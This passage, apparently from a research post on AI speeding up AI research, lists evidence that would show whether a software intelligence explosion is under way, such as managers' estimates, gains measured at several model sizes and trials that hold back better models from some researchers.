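- **The share of technical advances that AI produced,** sorted by type. If nearly all of them concerned code that is easy to check, a spurt would be more likely than lasting acceleration.
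- **Managers' estimates** of how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. These would help to show whether compute is a bottleneck, at almost no cost.
- **Efficiency gains measured at several sizes of model.** Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks for data of this kind. Davidson guesses that companies remeasure progress every few months on models near their current size, in which case inventions that work best at large scale would inflate estimates of the loop only slightly.

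Trials with better models would be the most informative, since they vary capability while holding chips and staff fixed. But they are awkward for a company racing its competitors, because it has to withhold its best model from some of its researchers. Short trials would be less disruptive, but they would miss any improvement that takes months to appear.
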